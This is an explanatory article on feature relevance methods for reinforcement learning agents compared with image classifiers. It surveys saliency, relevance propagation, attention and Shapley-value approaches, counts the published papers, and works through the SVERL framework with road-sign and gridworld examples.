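# Feature relevance methods for reinforcement learning agents, and why they have been studied less than for classifiers

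## How relevance scores work for classifiers, and how agents differ

Feature relevance methods explain a single output of a machine learning model by giving each part of the input a relevance score, a number for how much that part contributed to the output. Researchers also call these scores feature attributions or feature importances. When the input is an image, they usually draw the scores over it as a heatmap, called a saliency map. Most of the methods came out of work on image classifiers, models that name what is in a picture. Researchers have since applied them to reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error to choose a series of actions, such as the moves in a video game. They have studied the methods less for agents than for classifiers, as Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez noted in a 2020 review.

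### What a classifier outputs

An image classifier is a network that takes the pixels of a picture as input and produces a score for each class in its last layer. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, trained a classifier of this kind on 1.3 million photographs from ImageNet, a public collection in which every picture has one of 1,000 labels.

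Suppose a classifier assigns a probability of 0.90 to "robin" for a photograph of a robin on a branch. If we blur the bird, the probability falls to 0.15. If we blur the branch instead, it falls only to 0.88. One simple measure of relevance is the size of the drop, which is 0.75 for the bird and 0.02 for the branch. These scores describe the classifier, not robins. A high score for the branch would be a sign that the classifier relies on branches, perhaps because most robins in its training pictures sat on one.

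In symbols, let $f(x)$ be the single output under study (here the robin score) and let $x_1, \dots, x_d$ be the features of the input, such as its pixels. The method returns one score $\phi_i$ per feature. Many methods aim for scores that add up:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} \phi_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

Here $x'$ is a baseline, an input that represents the absence of information, such as a black or heavily blurred image. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, treats this equation as the closest thing the field has to a common target.

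### Five families of methods

A gradient method measures how fast the output changes when one pixel changes by a tiny amount. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a linear model, $S_c(I) = w^{T}I + b$, where the size of each weight in $w$ gives the importance of the matching pixel of image $I$ for class $c$. A deep network is not linear, but near a given image $I_0$ it is approximately linear, with weights $w = \partial S_c / \partial I$ taken at $I_0$. The size of that derivative at each pixel is the saliency map, which takes very little computation because one backward pass through the network produces all of it. The gradient can miss features that matter, however. If $f(x) = \min(x, 1)$ and $x = 3$, the slope is zero, yet setting $x$ to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0. Sarpong and Commey call this gradient saturation. One popular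 remedy, Integrated Gradients, averages the derivative along a straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies it by each feature's change from its baseline value, which makes the scores add up as in the equation above.

A perturbation method edits the input and records how the output changes, as in the robin example. It requires only the ability to run the model many times, not access to its internals. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across each picture and recorded the probability of the correct class at every position. In a photograph of a Pomeranian, that probability dropped sharply when the square hid the dog's face, and the most probable label became "tennis ball", since a ball was still in view. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, instead searched for the smallest region whose removal makes the score drop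 sharply. They tried replacing the region with a constant colour, random noise and blur, and found that the result depends heavily on the replacement. In one picture, the search with a constant colour left the object intact and lowered the score by adding sharp, unnatural marks to the sky. A falling score can therefore mean either that the region mattered or that the edited picture is unlike anything in the training data.

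Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts at the output and works backwards. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, set the relevance of the output neuron equal to the score $f(x)$. Each neuron then passes its relevance down to the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what each of them put in:

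$$R_{i \leftarrow k} = R_k \, \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}$$

where $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and $w_{ik}$ the weight of its connection to neuron $k$. If a neuron with relevance 3 received 4 from one input and −1 from another, it passes back 4 and −1. The total stays the same at every layer, so the pixel scores add up to $f(x)$. A positive score marks evidence for the class and a negative score evidence against it. The method also works on text, where, as *What is relevant in a text document?* describes, it gives each input variable one such number for every possible class. When the contributions nearly cancel, the denominator approaches zero and the shares blow up, and a common version of the rule adds a small constant to prevent this. Bach and colleagues define LRP by the constraints a solution must meet, so several propagation rules qualify and they need not produce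 the same map.

Some networks already compute something that looks like a relevance score. A transformer, the design behind most language models and many vision models, splits its input into tokens, which are pieces of text or patches of an image. At each layer it computes an attention weight for every pair of tokens, which sets how much of one token's content flows into the other. *There is More to Attention* (2025) gives the formula as $A = \mathrm{softmax}(QK^{T}/\sqrt{d})$, where $Q$ and $K$ are matrices that the network derives from the tokens and $d$ here is their width. Reading the weights as a map takes almost no extra computation, but it is less clear whether the map explains the output. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) acknowledges that the weights do not directly determine the output, but argues that they are still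 informative. *Holistically Explainable Vision Transformers* (2023) objects that the weights are never negative, so they cannot separate evidence for a class from evidence against it. A plain attention map is also the same whichever class is being explained. *Class-Discriminative Attention Maps for Vision Transformers* (2023) proposes scaling each weight by the token's relevance to the chosen class, which requires gradients that a plain attention map does not need.

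The Shapley value comes from game theory. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a fair way to divide a joint payoff among players. It needs a characteristic function $v$, which gives the payoff $v(C)$ that any group $C$ of players would get without the others. A player's Shapley value is the amount the player adds on joining, averaged over all the orders in which the players could join:

$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{C \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(|F|-|C|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl(v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\bigr)$$

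$F$ is the set of all players, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $C$ come before player $i$.

Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, illustrate the formula with a parliament of 100 seats. Parties A and B hold 49 each, party C holds 2, and a vote passes with a simple majority. The value $v$ of a group of parties is 1 if the group can pass a vote and 0 if it cannot. No party can pass a vote alone, but any two can, so the second party to join always raises $v$ from 0 to 1 and is credited with the full 1. Each party comes second in two of the six possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of one third, and party C has as much voting power as A or B despite holding only 2 seats.

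Shapley proved that only this rule satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the players' values add up to $v(F) - v(\emptyset)$, the whole payoff minus whatever an empty group gets.
- Linearity: if one game is a weighted sum of two others, each player's value in it is the same weighted sum.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every group receive the same value.
- Nullity: a player who adds nothing to any group receives zero.

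To explain a classifier, one treats the features as players and the class score as the payoff, with $v(C)$ as the score the model would give if only the features in $C$ were known. But a network needs a complete input, so researchers usually average over values the missing features might take. They can draw those values without regard to the known features (the marginal version), or draw only values that are likely given the known features (the conditional version). Beechey and colleagues show the difference with a model $f(X_1, X_2) = X_1$, which never uses $X_2$. The marginal version gives $X_2$ a score of zero, but the conditional version can give it some of the credit if $X_2$ is correlated with $X_1$, because knowing $X_2$ then tells you something about the output. Both calculations seem correct to me, but they measure different things. An exact calculation for $d$ features also needs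 $2^d$ values of $v$. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about 20 features, so for images researchers sample a limited number of orders or groups.

Every family of methods leaves the same freedom of choice, so the methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey give a simple example, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the point $(1, 1)$. With the baseline $(0, 0)$, Integrated Gradients gives each feature one half. With the baseline $(1, 0)$, it gives everything to $x_2$, the only feature that differs from the baseline. They also cite Krishna and colleagues, who compared six methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Editing the input can sometimes show that a relevance map is wrong. One method had highlighted the back bumper in a picture of a truck, but when Fong and Vedaldi obscured the bumper, the truck score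 rose from 0.717 to 0.850.

### The agent loop, through the game Breakout

In the Atari game Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks at the top. In the version that *IxDRL* (2023) describes, the player has four actions (do nothing, fire, right, left) and five lives, and loses a life each time the ball gets past the paddle. Bricks in the higher rows are worth more, and the six rows together hold 432 points, according to *A quantum-classical reinforcement learning model to play Atari games* (2024). *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) was the first work to train a deep network to control a game directly from the raw screen. Breakout was one of its seven games and has been a standard test ever since.

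An agent repeatedly observes a situation and acts, which affects what it observes next. In Breakout, the agent receives the screen and selects an action. The emulator, the program that runs the game, then returns the next screen and a reward, which is the change in the score. A trajectory is the ordered record of the states, actions and rewards in one run.

The state is the situation at one time step, described by a set of features. For a robot, these might be joint angles and speeds. A single frame of Breakout shows where the ball is but not which way it is going, so Mnih and colleagues gave their network the last four frames, each shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, for a total of 28,224 features. Stacking frames only partly solves this, because the state still leaves out anything that happened earlier, as Murphy (2024) points out in the overview *Reinforcement Learning*.

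A policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, is the rule that gives the probability of each action $a$ in each state $s$. What the policy should maximise is the return, the sum of future rewards with later rewards counted for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward that follows the action at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number from 0 to 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 that comes 15 steps later counts for $0.99^{15}$, or about 0.86. With $\gamma = 0$, only the immediate reward counts, so a Breakout agent would gain nothing by moving the paddle under a falling ball.

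The state value $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ if the agent follows policy $\pi$. The Q-value $Q^{\pi}(s, a)$ is the expected return if the agent first takes action $a$ and then follows $\pi$. Say the ball is falling towards the left and the paddle is in the middle. Moving left might have a Q-value of 6, while staying put and moving right have 2 each, because both probably lose a life. (I leave out the fire action.) If the policy moves left with probability 0.9 and takes each of the other two actions with probability 0.05, the state value is 0.9 × 6 + 0.05 × 2 + 0.05 × 2 = 5.6.

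The network of Mnih and colleagues takes in a state and outputs an estimated Q-value for every action. Its policy is usually to take the action with the highest Q-value. At the start of training all its moves were random, falling to one in ten after a million frames, so that it would try moves it did not yet rate highly. To keep the scale of the scores similar across games, the researchers counted every positive reward in training as 1. The Q-values therefore don't reflect differences in the size of positive rewards, and in Breakout a brick in the top row counted the same as one in the bottom row. Other agents learn the policy itself, and "actor-critic" agents learn a policy together with an estimate of value.

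### Where an agent differs from a classifier

For the robin photograph, the obvious quantity to explain is the robin score. For a frame of Breakout, one could explain the probability of moving left, the Q-value of moving left, the gap between that Q-value and the next best, the state value, or the return the agent actually collects. A classifier also has many outputs, one per class, but they all concern what is in the picture. An agent's outputs concern different things, and a feature can be relevant to one but not another. Suppose that hiding a brick lowers the three actions' Q-values from 6, 2 and 2 to 5, 1 and 1. The brick is then relevant to every Q-value and to the state value, but it does not affect which action has the highest Q-value. Beechey and colleagues sort these quantities into behaviour, outcomes and predictions.

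An agent's input also depends on its earlier actions. Naming one photograph has no effect on the next photograph, whereas moving the paddle left puts it further left in the next frame and may decide where the ball goes. The probability of a whole trajectory $\tau$ makes the dependence visible. Leaving out the rewards, it is

$$p(\tau) = p(s_0)\prod_{t} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\, p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

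and the policy $\pi$ appears at every step, so a different policy would meet different states. This holds in training as well. If the best-rated move is to go left, Mnih and colleagues observe, the training data fill up with situations from the left-hand side, and if the preferred move switches, so do the data. Successive states are also very alike, while the usual methods for training classifiers assume that examples are independent of one another. There is a case in between, which Murphy calls a contextual bandit. A system that picks an advertisement for a web page receives a reward if someone clicks, but its choice does not affect which page comes next. It acts, and it still has no influence on its future inputs.

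A classifier's answer is right or wrong as soon as it is given, but the effect of an agent's action may come much later. In Breakout, the angle at which the ball leaves the paddle determines which brick it hits, but the reward arrives only when the ball reaches the brick, after the paddle has moved several more times. In some games the delay can last thousands of time steps. Working out which of the many actions led to the reward is the problem of credit assignment, which *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) lists among the basic difficulties of reinforcement learning. A relevance score for a single frame measures only how that frame contributed to an output at that moment, not how the action contributed to the reward.

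Finally, an agent has no labelled correct answers to learn from. A classifier learns from labelled examples, such as pictures marked "dog" or "cat" (*Learning to Play*, 2026). An agent gets a reward after it acts, but nobody tells it which action would have been correct. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the reward can also be rare, noisy or late. Even the targets that Mnih and colleagues used to train their network came partly from the network's own earlier estimates, whereas a classifier's targets are fixed before training starts. The lack of labels also makes an agent's saliency maps harder to check. Simonyan and colleagues turned their classifier's maps into boxes around objects and entered them in a public contest whose organisers knew where the objects were, so the boxes could be scored; their error rate was 46.4 percent. There are no such reference boxes for a frame of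 Breakout, and no record of which pixels a good player should use.

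## What literature reviews show about the size of the gap

In *Explainability in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez (2020) observed that a large literature was developing on feature relevance for deep networks and for models that take images as input. They added that the use of explanation techniques beyond classification, for example in reinforcement learning, "has not been extensively studied". They gave no figures for the amount of research in either area.

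Heuillet and colleagues describe their review as non-exhaustive. Its main table lists 15 papers, and only one, on Atari agents, appears under the heading of saliency maps. Another shows an agent's attention weights as arrows between the boxes and keys of a puzzle game. Most of the rest explain agents by other means, such as splitting the reward into named parts or having the agent set itself sub-goals that a person can read. One paper uses Shapley values, but to divide a shared reward among cooperating agents rather than to score features. Heuillet and colleagues thought agents were hard to explain because deep reinforcement learning had only recently reached human-level performance, its networks can have millions of parameters, and algorithms and environments differ so much that most explanation methods fit only one task.

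Other researchers had the same impression. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, wrote that "very little work" had gone into explaining deep reinforcement learning agents, compared with an abundance for image classifiers, and they knew of no thorough study of saliency maps for agents. Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, wrote that agents had received "significantly less attention". Both papers introduce a new method, which gave their authors a reason to describe the field as empty. Puiutta and Veith (2020), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, had no new method to promote, but they also found plenty of sources on explaining AI models in general and fewer on agents. As far as they knew, theirs was the first overview of the subject. The impression was clearly common by 2020, although none of these researchers had counted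 the publications.

### Counting the papers

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026), a later and much larger survey, covers more than 250 papers published up to 2024, 238 of which deal directly with explaining agents. Saulières started with 12 earlier reviews, followed up the papers they cited, and added results from Google Scholar.

Saulières lists 32 works that use saliency maps: 15 with attention, 10 with perturbation and 7 with gradients. Most of them ran their experiments on Atari games. Another 13 papers explain an agent's action with SHAP, a widely used method for approximating Shapley values. Three use LIME, which alters the input many times and fits a linear model to the network's outputs, giving more weight to the altered inputs closest to the original. The linear model's coefficients serve as relevance scores. (The survey gives a subtotal of 15 for SHAP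 and LIME but lists 16 different papers.) Saulières separately lists six papers that use SHAP to describe a whole policy, usually by calculating scores for every state in one or more runs. Four of the six are among the 13, and the other two concern teams of cooperating agents, so the table below omits those two.

That makes 48 papers, about a fifth of the 238. By the publication dates in the survey, they divide as follows:

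| Kind of method | Up to 2020 | 2021 to 2024 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 7 | 8 | 15 |
| Perturbation | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Gradient | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| SHAP | 3 | 10 | 13 |
| LIME | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| All | 23 | 25 | 48 |

The total roughly doubled in four years, and SHAP accounts for much of the growth. Papers that use gradients or perturbation became rarer after 2020. The 2020 review by Heuillet and colleagues listed one of the 23 papers dated 2020 or earlier. Some of the others probably came out too late to be included, but the field was less empty than the review's table suggests.

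The true total is almost certainly higher than 48. Saulières calls saliency maps fashionable and does not try to list every paper on them. The Google Scholar search used words such as "explainable" and "transparent", so it could easily miss papers that mention only saliency or attention. The survey also stops at 2024, so it leaves out the 2025 framework by Beechey and colleagues, though not their earlier work on Shapley values.

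It is also not always clear which papers to count. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* by Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), which has the same title as Saulières's survey, lists 13 saliency-map works. One is a 2019 paper by Huber, Schiller and André that adapts layer-wise relevance propagation to agents. Milani and colleagues put it with the gradient methods, while Saulières puts it with attention. In most of the other attention papers, the researchers built an attention block into the agent's network near the input. These methods explain agents designed to produce a map and would not work on an agent without such a block.

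Relevance scores can also be a by-product of another kind of explanation. Puiutta and Veith describe a tree-shaped model, with a linear formula at each leaf, that is trained to imitate an agent's Q-values. In Mountain Car, a simulated task in which a car must build up speed to get over a hill, the model's influence scores were 376.86 for the car's velocity and 171.28 for its position. Saulières lists seven papers whose trees use linear formulas like these, but categorizes them under decision trees. Only two of the seven are also among the 48.

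The figures cover only papers on agents. None of the researchers who said that agents had received less attention counted the papers on classifiers, so the size of the gap is unknown. It is very plausible that classifiers have received more study, since many of the agent papers borrow their methods from work on classifiers.

### How the reviews sort the field

The categories in the 2020 reviews come from research on explaining models in general, and all of them would suit classifiers just as well. Heuillet and colleagues separate transparent algorithms, which people can understand directly, from post-hoc methods, such as saliency maps, which explain an agent after its training. Puiutta and Veith use the same division and add another between local explanations of a single decision and global explanations of the whole model.

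Later reviews use categories specific to agents. Milani and colleagues group explanations by whether they concern the features of the current state, the training experiences and rewards that shaped the behaviour, or the agent's behaviour over a long period. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) has separate branches for the agent's model, the reward, the state and the task. Cheng, Yu and Xing (2025), in *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, group methods by whether they identify important features, time steps or training data, or provide a policy that is readable in itself. Saulières sorts methods first by what they explain and then by how, and counts 176 works that explain a policy, 90 that explain a single action, and 13 that explain a sequence of interactions between the agent and its environment.

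Relevance scores nearly always fall into the group of methods that explain one action in one state, and Milani and colleagues point out how closely that group follows work on classifiers. If the state is the input and the action is the label, then explaining an action is the same as explaining why a network labelled an image "robin". They accept that this helps show the immediate context of a decision. But it leaves out the reward the agent is pursuing, the effect of the action on the environment, and what the agent will do next. A large share of the 48 papers may therefore explain an agent only in the way one would explain a classifier, and a count of papers does not show how many do more.

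In the survey by Milani and colleagues, the "feature importance" group includes plain-English explanations and decision trees that serve as policies, as well as saliency maps. It is the largest of their three groups, but it contains fewer papers on relevance scores than its size suggests.

Cheng and colleagues' examples suggest that interest may have moved from important features to important time steps. Nearly all their examples for features date from 2016 to 2019, and the one recent addition is a remark that Integrated Gradients could also be used. Their examples of methods that find important time steps date from 2021 to 2023, but they helped to develop some of these methods, so their selection may be biased. They also say that feature-level methods are often limited to low-level features and do not explain the agent's higher-level decisions.

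The reviews agree more about what the field lacks than about how to divide it. Heuillet and colleagues wanted general methods that would work across tasks, and explanations that non-experts could use. Puiutta and Veith complained that researchers forget the person who receives the explanation, and found that only five of the methods they had selected came with an evaluation of how satisfying or useful non-experts found them. Milani and colleagues asked for shared benchmarks, explanations specific to reinforcement learning, and more user studies, which they found in 12 of their 49 papers. Four years later Saulières asked for comparisons between methods, common metrics, better interfaces and, again, more user studies. Of the 238 papers on explaining agents in that survey, 55 included a user study, or 23 percent, compared with 24 percent in the 2022 survey. The two surveys chose their papers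 differently and cover every kind of explanation, so the similarity may be partly chance, but there is no sign of improvement.

### What researchers concluded from saliency maps

Paper counts do not show how carefully researchers use the methods. To examine this, *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) surveyed 90 conference papers on deep reinforcement learning that cited the original work on any of four kinds of saliency map: Jacobian maps, which use gradients; perturbation maps; object maps, which hide a whole object at a time; and attention maps. Eleven used saliency maps as evidence about how an agent behaves, making 46 claims between them.

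All 46 claims equate the bright areas of a map with what the agent is focusing on. One is that a Breakout agent is looking at the paddle and little else. Forty also offer an explanation of what the agent has learned or why it acts as it does. One of these explanations is that an agent in a racing game recognised the time of day from the background colour and was getting ready for a new race.

Only three of the 46 claims came with further experimental evidence. For one, the evidence was more saliency maps from additional runs of the game, which would not have helped if the maps were misleading. For the other two, the researchers changed the picture and watched how the agent responded, for instance by adding an object to test whether it had memorised the scene. None of the 21 claims from Jacobian maps or the nine from attention maps had further evidence.

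Some of the claims would be hard to test in any case. Atrey and colleagues quote a claim that an agent noticed a diver in a game, mistook it for an enemy and shot at it. A map can show that the pixels around the diver affect the output, but it is unclear what observation could show that the agent had not "misunderstood" them. Atrey and colleagues also suspect that researchers interpret the maps according to how they themselves play. People learn games by sorting things into objects and working out what causes what, so they may assume that a bright patch over the ball means the network has a concept of a ball.

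Eleven papers is a small sample, and claims from the same paper are not independent. The review measures how often researchers checked their claims, not how often the claims were true. Atrey and colleagues then tested a few such claims by experiment, but the 43 claims without further evidence could include many that are correct.

The review by Atrey and colleagues still offers the sharpest contrast between classifiers and agents in any of these papers. They cited three studies that had examined whether saliency maps were suitable as explanations for image classifiers, but said there was no corresponding literature for agents.

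### What has changed since 2020

The shortage of methods has eased the most. By 2020, researchers had already tried gradients, perturbation, relevance propagation, attention and Shapley values on agents, and the number of papers has since about doubled. But research on classifiers may have grown just as fast, so the gap between the two fields may not have narrowed.

The range of environments has widened unevenly. Greydanus and colleagues used only six Atari games, and Puri and colleagues added chess and Go. In 2020, Heuillet and colleagues found that most methods for explaining agents were made for games or robotics. The papers on SHAP and LIME in Saulières's survey include agents that control traffic lights, respond to emergencies in a power grid, run heating and air conditioning, and defend computer networks against attackers. In these problems the state is often a short list of measurements,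 which suits SHAP far better than thousands of pixels would. Some of this work began before 2020, and several of the applications appear in only one paper. Agents that see images are still usually studied on Atari games. One exception is a 2021 system by Bao, Yu and Kong that anticipates traffic accidents and highlights parts of the scene.

Testing has changed the least. Milani and colleagues called for shared benchmarks in 2022, and Saulières reports one dedicated to feature importance, which Xiong and colleagues published in 2024. It provides environments and ready-made explanation methods, and measures the fidelity of the scores, their stability and the time they take to compute. Cheng and colleagues say it is also common to test an explanation by removing whatever it ranks as most important and seeing whether the agent's performance drops, but the two studies they cite score time steps,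 not features. Saulières found that only 55 of the 238 papers compare their explanations with those of another method for agents, so readers of the other 183 can't directly tell whether the new method explains an agent any better than an existing one.

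## Formal analysis: what there is to explain in an agent

One has to choose which of an agent's outputs to explain before calculating relevance scores. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023) argued that earlier researchers had applied Shapley values to agents without working out what the scores meant. They proposed SVERL (Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning), a framework that separates what an agent does from how well it performs. In 2025 Beechey and colleagues extended it to cover behaviour, outcomes and predictions.

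### Three targets and their formulas

Behaviour is the probability that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. The outcome is the agent's expected return from $s$. A prediction is an estimate of that return by the agent's own network or an outside observer.

As with a classifier, the features are the players, and the characteristic function $v(C)$ is the value of the target when only the features in group $C$ are available. The hard part is choosing $v$, because a policy gives action probabilities for complete states only. For behaviour, the choice in SVERL is

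$$v^{a}_{\text{beh}}(C) = \sum_{s'} p^{\pi}(s' \mid s_C)\,\pi(a \mid s')$$

where $s_C$ stands for the values that the features in $C$ have in state $s$. The weight $p^{\pi}(s' \mid s_C)$ is the conditional steady-state distribution. It is the probability that an agent following policy $\pi$ is in state $s'$, given that the features in $C$ have those values. In other words, one takes all the states that look like $s$ as far as the available features go, and averages the probability of action $a$ over them, giving more weight to states the agent visits often. If $C$ contains every feature, only $s$ itself matches and the result is $\pi(a \mid s)$. If $C$ is empty, every state matches, and the result is how often the agent takes action $a$ overall. For an agent whose action is a quantity, such as the torque on a motor, the same average applies to the expected action.

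For outcomes, the characteristic function is the return of an agent with a modified policy $\mu$:

$$v_{\text{out}}(C) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\left[G_t \mid s_t = s\right], \qquad \mu(a \mid s_t) = \begin{cases} v^{a}_{\text{beh}}(C) & \text{if } s_t = s \\ \pi(a \mid s_t) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Whenever the modified agent is in $s$, the state being explained, it acts without the missing features. In every other state, it sees the full state and follows its original policy. Any change in the return must therefore come from what the agent does differently in $s$.

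For predictions, the formula averages an estimate of the state value, written $\hat{V}^{\pi}$, in the same way as the first formula averages action probabilities:

$$v_{\text{pred}}(C) = \sum_{s'} p^{\pi}(s' \mid s_C)\,\hat{V}^{\pi}(s')$$

The agent's policy does not change here. The features are hidden only from whoever makes the estimate, and the agent still sees all of them when it acts.

### The road-sign example

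Beechey and colleagues illustrate all three targets with a self-driving car that navigates a city by road signs. Each sign shows an arrow and the distance to the destination, which are the two features of the state. At the first junction, the arrow points right and the distance is 10 miles. The car turns right and comes to a second junction, where the arrow points left and the distance is 2 miles. It turns left and arrives.

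Two agents could drive this route identically but act differently if half the sign were covered. Agent A uses only the direction, and turns at random if it cannot see the arrow. Agent B can use either the direction or the distance. A right arrow or a distance of 10 miles is enough to make it turn right, and it turns at random only if it can see neither feature.

For Agent A at the first junction, the probability of turning right is 1 with both features, 1 with direction alone, 0.5 with distance alone and 0.5 with neither. With two features there are only two orders in which to reveal them, so each Shapley value is the average of two differences:

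$$\phi_{\text{direction}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(1 - 0.5) + (1 - 0.5)\right] = 0.5, \qquad \phi_{\text{distance}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(0.5 - 0.5) + (1 - 1)\right] = 0$$

For Agent B, the probability with distance alone is 1 instead of 0.5. Whichever feature comes first raises the probability from 0.5 to 1, and the other then adds nothing, so each feature gets ½ × 0.5 = 0.25. The scores for turning left are the negatives of these, since whatever makes a right turn more likely makes a left turn less likely.

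To explain outcomes, we need to define rewards. Each action gives a reward of −1 and reaching the destination adds 10, with no discounting. From the first junction, the car's route takes two actions, so its return is 8. Turning left there would have led to a different route with the same length and return. The return is 8 whatever the car can see, so the sign contributes nothing to it for either agent.

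At the second junction, by contrast, a right turn takes the car off the map and ends the trip with a return of −1. A left turn gives 9, which is 5 more than the average of 4 for a random turn. Agent A's direction feature gets all 5, and Agent B's two features get 2.5 each.

For predictions, suppose the estimates are accurate: 8 at the first junction and 9 at the second. The car makes half its decisions at each junction, so an observer who cannot see the sign would estimate 8.5. Either feature reveals which junction it is. At the first junction, the estimate therefore falls by 0.5, and this change is split equally between the two features. The table gives all the numbers for Agent B.

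| Junction | Target | Neither feature | Direction only | Distance only | Both | Score of direction | Score of distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Probability of turning right | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| First | Return | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| First | Predicted return | 8.5 | 8 | 8 | 8 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Second | Probability of turning left | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
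| Second | Return | 4 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Second | Predicted return | 8.5 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

At the first junction, the same arrow correctly gets three different scores. Its score is positive for behaviour because it makes the car turn right, zero for the outcome because the turn does not change the length of the trip, and negative for the prediction because a right arrow is a sign that the car still has a long way to go.

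### Why scores for a policy do not explain performance

Most earlier studies applied SHAP to an agent's policy, and a few applied it to the agent's estimates of state value. Someone who applied SHAP to Agent B's policy at the first junction would correctly learn that the sign affects the turn, but would be wrong to conclude that the car needs the sign to do well there.

In the road-sign example, both turns are equally good, but the problem is more general, as a small gridworld shows. The agent starts in square 1 or in square 2, just to the east, with equal probability. A gap in the grid blocks the way north from square 1, so the best policy is to go east to square 2 and then north three times to the goal. Each move gives a reward of $-1$, even if it is blocked, and reaching the goal gives a reward of 10. The features are the agent's $x$ and $y$ coordinates.

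Only runs that start in square 1 ever visit it, so the agent spends 1/7 of its time there and 2/7 in each of the other three squares on its route, which are square 2 and the two squares north of it. With neither coordinate, the modified agent in square 1 goes east with probability 1/7 and bumps into the gap the rest of the time. It needs seven tries on average, and its expected return is 0. With $x$ alone it can tell that it is in square 1, since the best policy visits no other square in that column, and its return is 6. With $y$ alone it could be in square 1 or square 2, and square 2 is twice as likely. It goes east with probability 1/3, needs three tries on average, and gets a return of 4. The scores for the outcome are

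$$\phi_x = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(6 - 0) + (6 - 4)\right] = 4, \qquad \phi_y = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(4 - 0) + (6 - 6)\right] = 2$$

so $x$ matters twice as much as $y$ for the return. The same action probabilities also give the scores for behaviour. For the probability of going east, $x$ gets 16/21, or about 0.76, and $y$ gets 2/21, or about 0.10. By that measure, $x$ matters eight times as much. Going from a 1 in 7 chance of the right move to a 1 in 3 chance is a small change in probability, but it saves the agent four wasted moves.

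In square 2, knowing $y$ makes the agent do worse because it can no longer rule out being in square 1, so it is more likely to waste a move by going east. The outcome score of $y$ there is about −0.17, compared with 0.33 for $x$.

Even the ranking of features can differ. In another gridworld from the 2023 paper, Beechey and colleagues found a square where $x$ contributed more than $y$ to the probability of the best move, but the two contributed equally to performance because $x$ also made the worst move more likely.

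Scores for an estimate of value do not explain performance either, even though the estimate concerns the return. Beechey and colleagues used a grid two squares wide and three high, with goals along the top row, where going north is always best. The Q-value of going north is 8 in the bottom row and 9 in the middle row. In a bottom square, learning $y$ lowers the estimate from 8.5 to 8, so $y$ gets a score of −0.5. But an agent that always goes north would do equally well without its $y$ coordinate, so the outcome score for $y$ is 0.

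The opposite mismatch occurs in noughts and crosses. An agent that plays perfectly against a perfect opponent always draws, so the predicted return is 0 in every position and every square has a prediction score of 0. In one position, however, the agent must block the opponent from completing a line. The opponent's two marks have the highest outcome scores there, because the agent might play elsewhere and lose if it couldn't see them.

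Prediction scores sometimes match behaviour. Beechey and colleagues describe a dice game in which the agent's goal is a total of at least 10. It can re-roll either die, and after each action there is a 50 percent chance that the game ends. The best policy keeps fives and sixes. With a roll of 3 and 6, the 3 gets a prediction score of −0.22 and the 6 gets 0.23. Across all possible rolls, a die has a negative score exactly when the best policy re-rolls it. Beechey and colleagues suggest that such scores could help an agent decide what to change. This will not work everywhere. In the road sign example, the car cannot improve its position by changing the sign.

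Averaging the scores over many states can also give a misleading summary of a policy. Beechey and colleagues prove that if one weights each state by how often the agent visits it, the average behaviour and prediction scores of every feature are exactly zero. Both scores are Shapley values that measure departures from an average over states, and these departures cancel out. For turning right, for example, the arrow scores 0.25 at the first junction and −0.25 at the second. Outcome scores need not cancel, because their starting point is not an average over states. The 2023 paper gives another way to compute a global score, by removing features in every state instead of just one. In the grid with the gap, this gives 1.43 for $x$ and 0.64 for $y$.

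### How to model a missing feature

All these numbers depend on what the agent would do without a feature, and there are at least four ways to decide that. Shapley's axioms do not help with the choice, because they guarantee a unique set of scores only for a given characteristic function. A different function gives a different set that is just as "fair".

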